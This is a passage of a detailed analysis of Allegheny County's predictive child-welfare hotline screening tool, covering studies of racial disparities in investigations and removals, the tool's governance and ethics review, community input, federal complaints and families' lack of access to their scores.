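Cheng and colleagues used county data on 51,750 children reported from August 2016 to May 2018, counting a child once for each report. They left out reports that staff had to investigate and families with open or completed cases. They compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more and closing all other reports. They chose 15 because the tool's display labeled such scores "high" and because staff would have investigated about as many children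 under this policy as they actually did.

Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 points. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

In April 2022 the county told the researchers that some of the identification numbers in their data covered more than one child, and sent them a better dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with 35,697 records. The gaps were now 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for staff with the tool, so the main finding did not change.

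But the correction upset the reason for choosing 15. In the new data, the rule would investigate 59 percent of Black and white children, while staff investigated only 47 percent. Part of the difference between the gaps could therefore come from how many families each would investigate. The published counts allow a check at two other cutoffs:

| Rule or decision-maker (corrected data) | Black children | White children | Gap |
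|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, "mandatory" referrals only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, scores of 10 or more | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff had the smallest gap in every comparison, but their advantage looks larger with the cutoff of 15 than in the other comparisons. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* avoids this problem by having the tool alone select exactly as many referrals for investigation as staff had. The tool's gap was 15 points, compared with 9 for staff. That difference of about six points is the fairest estimate of how much staff narrowed the gap, although it relies on the scores that the software fault had distorted.

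Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is true, and staff never repaired a gap that the tool had already created. But the comparison is useful for judging a plan to replace staff with the tool, which Eubanks and other critics fear the county might one day adopt to save money.

### How staff ended up with a smaller gap

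In the original data, for 22.3 percent of Black children, the imagined rule would have opened an investigation and staff did not. For another 13.1 percent, staff opened one and the rule would not have. The figures for white children were 17.6 and about 19.5 percent. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 29.5 percent, which does not fit its totals.) The staff's investigation rate was therefore 9.2 percentage points lower than the rule's for Black children and 1.9 points higher for white children. Most of the narrowing came from staff closing reports about Black families.

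In 2021 Cheng and colleagues asked nine screeners and four supervisors about this pattern. Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on a family's race. Five screeners said they considered race, but only to account for bias in who gets reported. One of them described a fifteen-year-old boy who needed nine root canals. The screener believed the boy's dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white.

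Others described correcting the tool for reasons unrelated to race. Six screeners and three supervisors thought it scored families with long public agency records too high. One screener wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Black families appear more often in agency records, so staff who give those records less weight will narrow the gap even if, as one supervisor put it, that is "not the intention, just the outcome."

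This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The researchers showed figures on race to staff before asking about those figures. The decisions in the data were also three to five years old and involved an earlier version of the tool.

It is also unclear whether the staff's decisions were better. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes the study as showing that workers reduced bias by overriding "erroneous decisions", but a smaller gap doesn't show that the tool was wrong about the families concerned. Cheng and colleagues tried to measure accuracy by counting an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and staff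 for 50.4 percent, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. The measure is weak because an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

### Staff before the tool against staff with it

Rittenhouse and colleagues published the latest version of their study in July 2026. It covers 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They count a referral as Black if it names at least one Black child, and as white if it names a white child and no Black child. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose in the paper that they built the tool, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data-analytics company.

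The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. After the launch, staff investigated white referrals 0.7 points less often than before and Black referrals 4.0 points less often. The change in the gap is the second figure minus the first:

−4.0 − (−0.7) = −3.3 points.

The gap therefore fell from 10.9 to 7.6 points, or by 31 percent. Subtracting the change in the white rate from the change in the Black rate removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a shortage of investigators. The remainder is the tool's effect on the gap, if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Because staff used the tool for both groups, the method cannot measure the tool's effect on either group's rate.

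Some of the gap reflects differences between the referrals. Before the tool, staff investigated Black families 6.4 percentage points more often than white families even when the referrals had similar scores, allegations, callers and children's ages. This smaller gap fell by 3.1 points, or 48 percent, after the tool was introduced.

The assumption of a stable gap is hard to check. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend before the launch, but the quarterly figures vary a lot, and the gap was unusually small in the last full quarter before it. The later gaps do not look smaller than that quarter's. In the yearly figures, the gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, although the drop lasted among the highest-scoring families. The county also changed its rules on field screens and gave screeners a new role in the month of the launch, although the researchers write that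 they know of no other change to screening at the time.

Other researchers have compared the same two periods, or parts of them, and found less change:

| Study | Gap before the tool | Gap with the tool | Gap for the tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, original data | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected data | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022) | 9 | 9 | 15 |
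| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | |

Every study that includes the tool alone finds a much wider gap between Black and white families for the tool than for staff. The studies disagree about whether staff improved after they got the tool. The first three rows cover 2015 to 2017 or 2018, while Rittenhouse and colleagues have five more years of data from before the launch and at least sixteen more months from after it, so they can detect smaller changes. But over ten years, more things besides the tool could have affected the gap. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also could not rule out a moderate change in either direction, so its result is not strong evidence against theirs.

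In the second Stanford evaluation, the gap in GPS investigations shrank by an estimated 32 percent. This is almost the same proportion as in Rittenhouse and colleagues' study, but the evaluators did not mark it as statistically significant.

The Colorado trial that withheld scores at random provides some independent support. Grimon and Mills found in *Better Together?* that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4 percent of the children involved with that agency were Black. If the share was the same among the trial's 4,681 children, fewer than 200 were Black.

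### How the estimates changed

The study's estimates changed a good deal between drafts. The first draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022), reported no significant effect on the overall gap in investigations, but found that the gap nearly closed among families with scores of 19 or 20. The 2023 draft reported a 19 percent reduction in the overall gap. The main figures in the 2024 draft are the same as those in the published version.

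| Version | Reduction in the overall gap in investigations | Reduction among the highest scores | Reduction in the gap in removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Not significant | 9.6 points, or 98% (scores 19–20) | 2.9 points, or 76% (investigated families only) |
| June 2023 | 19% | | 3 points, or 70% (investigated families only) |
| July 2026 | 3.3 points, or 31% | 6.0 points, or 65% (scores 18–20) | 1.7 points, or 48% (all referrals) |

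The direction of the result is more certain than its size, which evidently depends on choices about which families to include and how to group them. Some of these figures measure different things, and revisions are normal in research. The later definition of the highest scores also fits the county's cutoff better.

### Did the default bring in more white families?

In the published study, the gap narrowed most among referrals that scored 18 to 20, most of which fall under the default to investigate. Before the tool, staff investigated Black families in this group at a rate 9.2 percentage points higher than white families, after adjustment for the type of referral. The tool's introduction cut that gap by 6.0 percentage points.

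A default can have this effect without taking race into account. Suppose staff used to close the reports of 30 in 100 high-scoring Black families and 40 in 100 high-scoring white families. If the default turns half of these closed reports into investigations, it adds 15 Black families and 20 white ones, and the gap shrinks from ten points to five. In general, if the default opens the same share d of the reports that staff would have closed in each group,

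new gap = (1 − d) × old gap.

Investigations increase more for white families because staff had been closing more of their reports. If the family in the teacher's call is white, for instance, the brother's score of 18 may lead to an investigation that staff would not have opened before.

The observed effect seems too large for this mechanism alone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that, among families who should have had an alert, the share of reports that staff closed fell from 35 to 23 percent, so d is about one third. If d were the same for both races, a gap of 9.2 points would have shrunk by about three points, half the reduction that Rittenhouse and colleagues found. This is only a rough check, because the two studies cover different years and versions of the score. If it is right, staff decisions about white families changed more than the formula predicts, or staff also became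 less inclined to investigate some high-scoring Black families.

After the launch, staff investigated high-scoring white families more often and lower-scoring ones less often, so the rate for white families as a whole barely changed. The corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues also show little change for white children, from 42.7 to 43.1 percent. The overall gap narrowed mainly because the rate for Black families fell by four points.

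The default also cannot explain the whole change. If about a quarter of referrals are in the highest-scoring group, narrowing the gap there by six points lowers the overall gap by roughly 1.5 points, less than half of the 3.3-point change. The gap narrowed among families with lower scores too, and most of them had no default. The Colorado result, which involved no default, suggests that information from the score can narrow a gap.

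Rittenhouse and colleagues also measured missed cases, which are referrals that staff closed and in which a child entered foster care within six months. These fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of white referrals, a drop of 22 percent, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of Black referrals, a drop of 11 percent. The researchers take the larger percentage drop among white referrals as consistent with the tool adding mostly high-risk white families to the pool. But if these rates are shares of all referrals, as the size of the related figures implies, missed cases fell by about three per 1,000 in both groups, and the percentage drop is twice as large for white referrals only because their starting rate was half as high.

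The researchers also argue that the tool restrained individual screeners with unusually large gaps. Among the 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals in each period, gaps varied much less after the launch. This evidence is weak because some of the extreme gaps may have been due to small numbers of referrals. A screener with ten Black and ten white referrals could easily show a gap of 20 points by chance.

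### The gap in removals

The tool can affect the gap in removals only by changing which families investigators visit. To measure its effect on that gap, Rittenhouse and colleagues could also use CPS referrals as a control group. They couldn't do this for the gap in investigations, because staff investigate every CPS referral.

This method, triple differences, subtracts the change in the CPS gap from the change in the GPS gap. If judges or caseworkers had become less likely to remove Black children for reasons unrelated to the tool, both gaps should have narrowed. The figures below come from the study's simplest version of the calculation, for 2015 to 2019, and show the gap in the share of referrals that led to a removal within three months:

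| Type of referral | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3.90 | 2.04 | −1.86 |
| CPS | 2.94 | 2.72 | −0.22 |

The difference between the two changes is −1.64 points. Adjusting for the year, the season and the kind of referral makes it −1.7 points, or 48 percent of an earlier gap of 3.5 points. The CPS gap barely changed, so a general shift in the agency is a less likely explanation.

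The estimate is uncertain, however. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and its margin of error runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no reduction. In the simplest calculation, removals after GPS referrals fell by about 1.4 points for Black children and rose by about 0.5 points for white children. If the tool was responsible, it narrowed this gap mostly by reducing removals of Black children.

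### Does a smaller gap mean fewer harmful investigations?

A county can close the gap between Black and white families without sparing any family an investigation. For example, if staff investigate 50 of 100 Black families and 40 of 100 white families, they can equalize the rates by investigating ten more white families who need no help.

According to an early account of the tool's results, the gap in opened cases had narrowed because more white children had cases opened. NCCPR (2019) objected that the county was presenting wider intervention in white families as racial progress. The later data on investigations fit this criticism only in part. Staff did investigate more high-scoring white families, but the overall gap narrowed mainly through fewer investigations of Black families.

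Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to count unnecessary investigations in two ways, as those that did not lead to a removal within six months and as those that did not substantiate any allegation:

| Share of GPS referrals | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated, no removal | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

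Investigations without a removal and investigations that substantiated nothing both became less common for Black and white families, while among CPS referrals both became more common. The researchers conclude that the tool probably reduced disparities while leaving both groups better off. But the racial gap in investigations without a removal hardly changed, going from 5.8 to 5.6 points. Black families also remained more likely than white families to go through an investigation that substantiated nothing, though that gap fell from 3.1 to 2.4 points.

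Investigations that did not lead to a child's removal also became more common among the highest-scoring families of both races, who are investigated by default. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these families may have benefited from services, and that missing a child in serious danger is worse than investigating a family unnecessarily. They may be right, but the study doesn't measure the harm an investigation can do to a family. It also counts a removal as proof that the investigation was necessary, although the agency may have removed some children who could safely have stayed at home.

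To separate unfair differences from justified ones, the researchers also estimated the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children who were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if staff left them at home. This gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. The researchers can give only ranges because nobody knows what would have happened at home to the children whose families staff investigated. Even at the low end of the range, staff using the tool investigated Black families more often than white families with the same estimated risk.

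## Who could change the tool, and did affected families have a say?

Allegheny County DHS can change the tool with little technical work. It keeps the model's weights in an application designed for easy updates, and it controls the labels and defaults in its own hotline software. The county's documents usually name the people who took part in a change and often give their reasons, but they seldom show that anyone outside the agency and the research team altered the result.

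### Five decisions

| Decision | Who made it | Whom they consulted | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a hotline tool (2015–2016) | DHS and the developers | Community groups, funders, two ethicists | Staff could not use the records consistently |
| Leave out race (before the launch) | DHS, on the developers' recommendation | Staff and "community stakeholders" | Race did not help identify deaths and near-deaths |
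| Drop re-referral (2018) | DHS and the developers | Hotline staff | Weak link to serious harm, racial imbalance in reports, staff doubts |
| Widen the low-risk rule (2019) | DHS leadership | Frontline staff, in general terms | No specific reason |
| Keep the tool after criticism (2022 onward) | DHS | No documented consultation | Favorable evaluations |

The decision about whether to include race has the clearest history. After talking to staff and stakeholders, the county made the decision depend on whether race improved the tool's accuracy enough to justify including it. The developers then recommended leaving it out. The documents do not record what the stakeholders argued, so it is unclear whether they influenced the county's test.

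The county gave written reasons for dropping re-referral, including the screeners' experience, and a technical reason for dropping the benefits data. No document links either change to Eubanks's book, though the timing might suggest that outside criticism also played a part. The county published a reply to the book on January 31, 2018, and ten months later it launched a version of the tool without re-referral or the benefits data Eubanks had criticized.

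The county's reason for widening the low-risk rule is less clear. In April 2019, Allegheny County DHS complained that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model, and said it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. Four months later it approved the wider rule. It may have done so to increase concurrence, since a wider rule puts more families under a default. But the county has not said so, and the change did not make the default harder to override.

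### The argument that not using the tool would be wrong

Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the plan for the county. They worked from two papers the developers wrote in February and March 2016. Allegheny County DHS published their analysis with its reply.

Dare and Gambrill argued that because hotline staff already make these decisions, and make mistakes, the tool should be compared with other ways of deciding, not with a perfect one. A more accurate tool wrongly labels fewer families and misses fewer children in danger. They believed that predictive models were more accurate than both checklists and experienced professionals. They concluded that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise serious ethical problems, and found it hard to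 imagine an ethical argument against using it.

The comparison with existing practice is sound, because a county that rejects a model still has to screen calls somehow. But the conclusion is too strong. When the county decided how to handle race, the developers gave up a little accuracy because of concerns about racial bias, and those concerns are an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument.

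The argument also depends on which outcomes the tool predicts accurately. The developers compared their model with Structured Decision Making (SDM), a checklist that about two thirds of states use in some form. In Allegheny County's data, the riskiest 7 percent of children were 23 times as likely to be placed in foster care as the low-risk group. In a Californian study of SDM, the ratio was 9. But that version of SDM was meant to predict repeated maltreatment, not placement, and the study followed families for 18 months instead of two years.

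A later study compared a predictive model with SDM within California. Allegheny County DHS reports that 74.9 percent of the children the model ranked in the top 7 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group chosen with SDM. This is better evidence, although Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, led the study. It supports the claim that models predict removals better than checklists do. Because the study compared accuracy, it does not show whether children fare better when staff act on those predictions.

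### The reviewers' conditions

Dare and Gambrill made their approval subject to recommendations. They said the county should train staff to expect errors and resist confirmation bias, restrict access to the scores, and keep monitoring the tool. They also said that interventions should be supportive, effective and no more intrusive than necessary, and that the county should not use the tool as an opportunity to cut child-protection resources. Finally, they called for rules on using information about people who are not the main concern of a call. In the teacher's case, those people might include the fourteen-year-old's father.

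In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), Allegheny County DHS agreed with the overall verdict and described its training, limits on access and the two evaluations it had commissioned. It did not accept that consent and privacy were areas of concern, saying that the tool used only data the county owned and screeners could already open. It announced no rules for information about peripheral family members and made no commitment on resources.

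The reply about data is reasonable as far as access goes. Dare and Gambrill had made a similar point but added that its strength depended on whether a diligent screener could have found the same information. A screener could read each record but could not have weighed more than a hundred variables against the histories of thousands of other families, so the score is new information about a family even if every record behind it was already available.

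The reviewers compared the tool with police who stop and search young Black men because earlier police did so. They thought the hotline was different because a high score leads to a closer look at the family and to help, while a search is not designed to prevent further searches. That difference holds only if families experience an investigation as help, and the developers themselves wrote that an investigation can harm a family. Past reports, including unsubstantiated ones, also raise later scores, so part of the feedback loop that worried the reviewers in policing exists here too.

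The reviewers were somewhat reassured by field screens, the home visits that staff had to make before closing a report about a child under seven. The developers had found that staff who had to make a visit were more inclined to screen out Black children. For older children, whose cases needed no visit, staff were more inclined to screen in Black children than white ones. The county cited this finding in its response, and in the same paragraph announced that it was lowering the age for required visits. The presence of a child aged four to six would no longer make a visit compulsory by itself. The finding compares younger children with older ones, so something other than the visits may explain it. But if the county believed the visits made the difference, its new rule weakened a protection that the reviewers had counted in the plan's favor.

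### How independent were the reviewers?

The county called the ethicists Dare and Gambrill independent in 2017, and its current web page still does. The developers' 2017 report contradicts this, listing both as members of the consortium that bid for the project and won the contract in 2014. The county's usual list of the winning team includes six other researchers but omits Dare and Gambrill.

NCCPR's *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022) makes a related objection, that one reviewer was a faculty colleague of one of the tool's creators. The county's documents support this only loosely. They list Dare at the same university as Irene de Haan, who was on the winning team but is not an author of the report on the model. NCCPR also complained that the review cited only work by the developers or a reviewer. This is essentially correct, since all six items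 in the review's reference list have a developer or a reviewer as an author. One is a favorable review of predictive modelling that Dare wrote for New Zealand's government in 2013.

This means the county cannot cite the review as an independent opinion. It does not make the argument wrong, and readers can judge its steps for themselves.

The approval also relied on the tool scoring families only after a call, and not every child at birth, a limit that Dare and Gambrill thought mattered ethically. The county later developed Hello Baby, which does score newborns unless their parents opt out, and commissioned new reviews for it. According to NCCPR, one of those reviewers, Michael Veale of University College London, warned of "function creep," the spread of a system beyond its original purpose. He suggested a legally binding declaration of what the scores could be used for. The county's account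 of its policies describes no such protection for the hotline score. In 2019, DHS listed several possible new uses for that score, including replacing the risk assessment that the state requires during investigations. The county wrote in 2024 that investigators still did not see the score, but the leadership that made this rule could change it.

### What the meetings changed

The county held six meetings about the project. At the first three, it collected feedback from funders and what it called key external stakeholders. The other three were open meetings, to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. DHS also updated existing bodies such as its Children, Youth and Families Advisory Board.

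Marc Cherna, then the department's director, said in a May 2019 county press release that the launch had come after "a lengthy community engagement process." The county has also written that feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout its development, but it gave no example, though the discussions about race come closest. In December 2016, Hornby Zeller interviewed people from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. They were positive about the tool and wanted the county to keep them informed. The county's description of the interviews does not mention parents who had been investigated.

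The documents show that hotline staff had much more influence. The developers added the current allegation because screeners asked for it, and screeners' doubts helped end the re-referral score. The decision to score every child in a household also followed advice from frontline staff. Staff used the tool every day and could point to cases where it seemed wrong. Families had no comparable way to find such cases because they did not see the scores.

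### What parents and others said in 2022

*Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), by Logan Stapleton and seven co-authors, reports on seven discussion groups with 35 people affected by such systems, including parents, attorneys, social workers and administrators of nonprofit agencies. According to the county's summary, the responses were negative overall. Participants thought that predictive models widened surveillance, made agencies more punitive and perpetuated racism. They did not want the models to use demographic information or ZIP codes. They would have preferred to give the money to families, and they wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use the technology.

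The county replied in its April 2024 research review that these concerns "did not appear justified." It noted that nobody had shown participants the evidence that such tools reduce racial gaps, and that some comments were about child welfare in general. The county described the wider problem as a gap between perception and reality.

That reply is somewhat persuasive about race, because participants made a claim that evidence can test. But three of the studies the county relies on came out after the discussion groups met, so the researchers could not have shown them to participants. Only the first Stanford evaluation, from 2019, was available.

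Other objections did not rest on misperceptions. The tool does use ZIP code data, namely the census poverty rate for each ZIP code area. Another objection was that public money should go to families rather than to prediction. The first version cost about $1.2 million, including the evaluations, or roughly $75 for each referral the hotline received in 2017. That would not have gone far as direct aid, but whether it was the right use of the money is a question of priorities, which a better estimate of racial gaps cannot settle.

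The thirty-five people in the groups cannot represent all the families reported to the hotline, and they discussed predictive models in general as well as this one. Their request for more involvement still deserved an answer. The county's review lists four future tasks: a training module, feedback to screeners on their overrides, a clearer display and more evaluations. None gives families a role, though the county promised to keep the public informed.

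### Policy without a vote

The ACLU argues that the developers' technical choices were "de facto policy decisions without meaningful democratic oversight." This argument is strongest for choices that changed which families staff would see as high-risk, such as showing one score for a whole household. The county and the developers debated at length how to display scores, but only among themselves. No vote by elected officials on the tool or its cutoffs appears in the county's accounts of the bidding, meetings and reviews.

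The county could answer that its department works under an elected government and has been unusually open. It published the list of variables, commissioned evaluations, and gave the ACLU data and weights that few agencies would release. But the report explaining the cutoffs is dated 2017, after staff had been using them for months. Being able to criticize rules already in force did not give people a say in setting them.

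The county did not answer the ACLU's two requests for comment before the audit came out in 2023. This was unusual, because the county had publicly rebutted Eubanks's book in 2018 and an Associated Press article in May 2022, according to an older version of its web page. The county may have had good answers to some of the audit's findings, but its April 2024 review of research on the tool does not include them or cite the audit.

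Allegheny County has instead answered critics with evaluations. In September 2023, it published a summary of the second Stanford study that included a table of three studies. The county wrote that there was "striking alignment" among them on racial disparities. It described the work by Rittenhouse and colleagues as independent, although two of its three authors had built the tool. In the table, the county marked only one of the three Stanford results as statistically significant, the narrower gap in opened cases. When it reprinted the figures in 2024, it left out the significance marks, so readers could not tell that the reported elimination of the gap in removals might be due to chance.

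The county had already announced in 2019 that Stanford would continue its work and add removals to the outcomes it studied, so the criticism did not prompt the evaluation itself.

### What came of the federal scrutiny?

Associated Press reporters Ho and Burke wrote that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had cited the agency's 2022 article when urging people to file formal complaints about the tool. Two of the people the lawyers approached said the complaints were meant to set out their own concerns that the tool could worsen bias against disabled people, including families with mental health issues. Fortune (2023) reported that several people filed complaints in the fall of 2022.

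One complaint concerned the Hackneys, a couple with developmental disabilities. They took their baby daughter to the hospital because she refused to eat, and the county placed her in foster care. Youth Today reported that she was still there more than a year later and that federal lawyers planned to interview the parents. The couple wondered whether the tool had singled them out, but did not know. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* adds that their lawyer filed the complaint after the Justice Department contacted her, and that she filed or helped with similar complaints for two other families in the county.

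Youth Today describes a department investigation already under way, while ABA Journal says the department was considering a formal one. Neither report nor the county's later publications mention a finding, a settlement or a lawsuit. The scrutiny therefore did not settle whether the tool broke the law, and there is no documented change to the tool as a result.

At the end of October 2026, the county's web page still described the tool as in use and announced no decision from 2025 or 2026 to replace, restrict or end it.

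### Can a family see or correct its score?

Under the access policy the county published in 2019, only call screeners and their supervisors may see a score. That excludes parents, their lawyers and the courts. A judge must approve a removal but does not learn whether a high-risk label helped start the investigation that led to it.

Suppose an investigator visits the teacher's pupil because her brother scored 18. Their mother will learn that somebody made a report, but not that the girl scored only 8 or that her own past treatment at a public clinic added three points to the boy's score. Even if she guessed that the tool had played a part, the county describes no procedure for challenging it. The supervisor's power to override the label is no substitute, because the supervisor uses it before the family knows about the decision.

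She might be able to correct the score indirectly. The software calculates a new score for each referral, so once someone fixes an error in the county's records, it will not affect later scores. State rules also require the removal of old reports after a set time. But a parent cannot easily correct a record without knowing that it exists and that it counts. If the record is accurate, such as one showing that a parent once spent a night in the county jail, there is nothing to correct and the model continues to count it.

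Screeners can report a score that looks wrong, but they cannot change it. Relying on the agency to catch errors has limits. Because of a software fault in Version 1, most of the scores that staff saw over at least seventeen months were wrong, and the affected families had no way to notice. Dare and Gambrill had praised predictive models as more transparent than human judgment, in the sense that evaluators can measure a model's errors, as researchers later did with this fault. That kind of transparency does not help a family find out why an investigator came.

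### Oregon's decision to stop

Other agencies have stopped using such tools. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, a reprint of the Associated Press article, reports that Illinois had already dropped a predictive model. In 2022, Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff that they would stop using its hotline tool, which was based on Allegheny County's, at the end of June. The department said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. The announcement came weeks after the article appeared, but the timing alone does not show that the article was the reason.

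Oregon replaced its model with Structured Decision Making, a checklist that caseworkers fill in. Under Dare and Gambrill's argument, the switch could itself be morally wrong if the checklist is less accurate, but Oregon's officials gave more weight to disparities. Allegheny County's 2024 review criticized such checklists as subjective, prone to errors when workers fill them in, and rarely tested on local families. It compared them with predictive models mainly on accuracy, and did not address whether families would find a caseworker's answers on a form easier to understand or dispute than a model's score.
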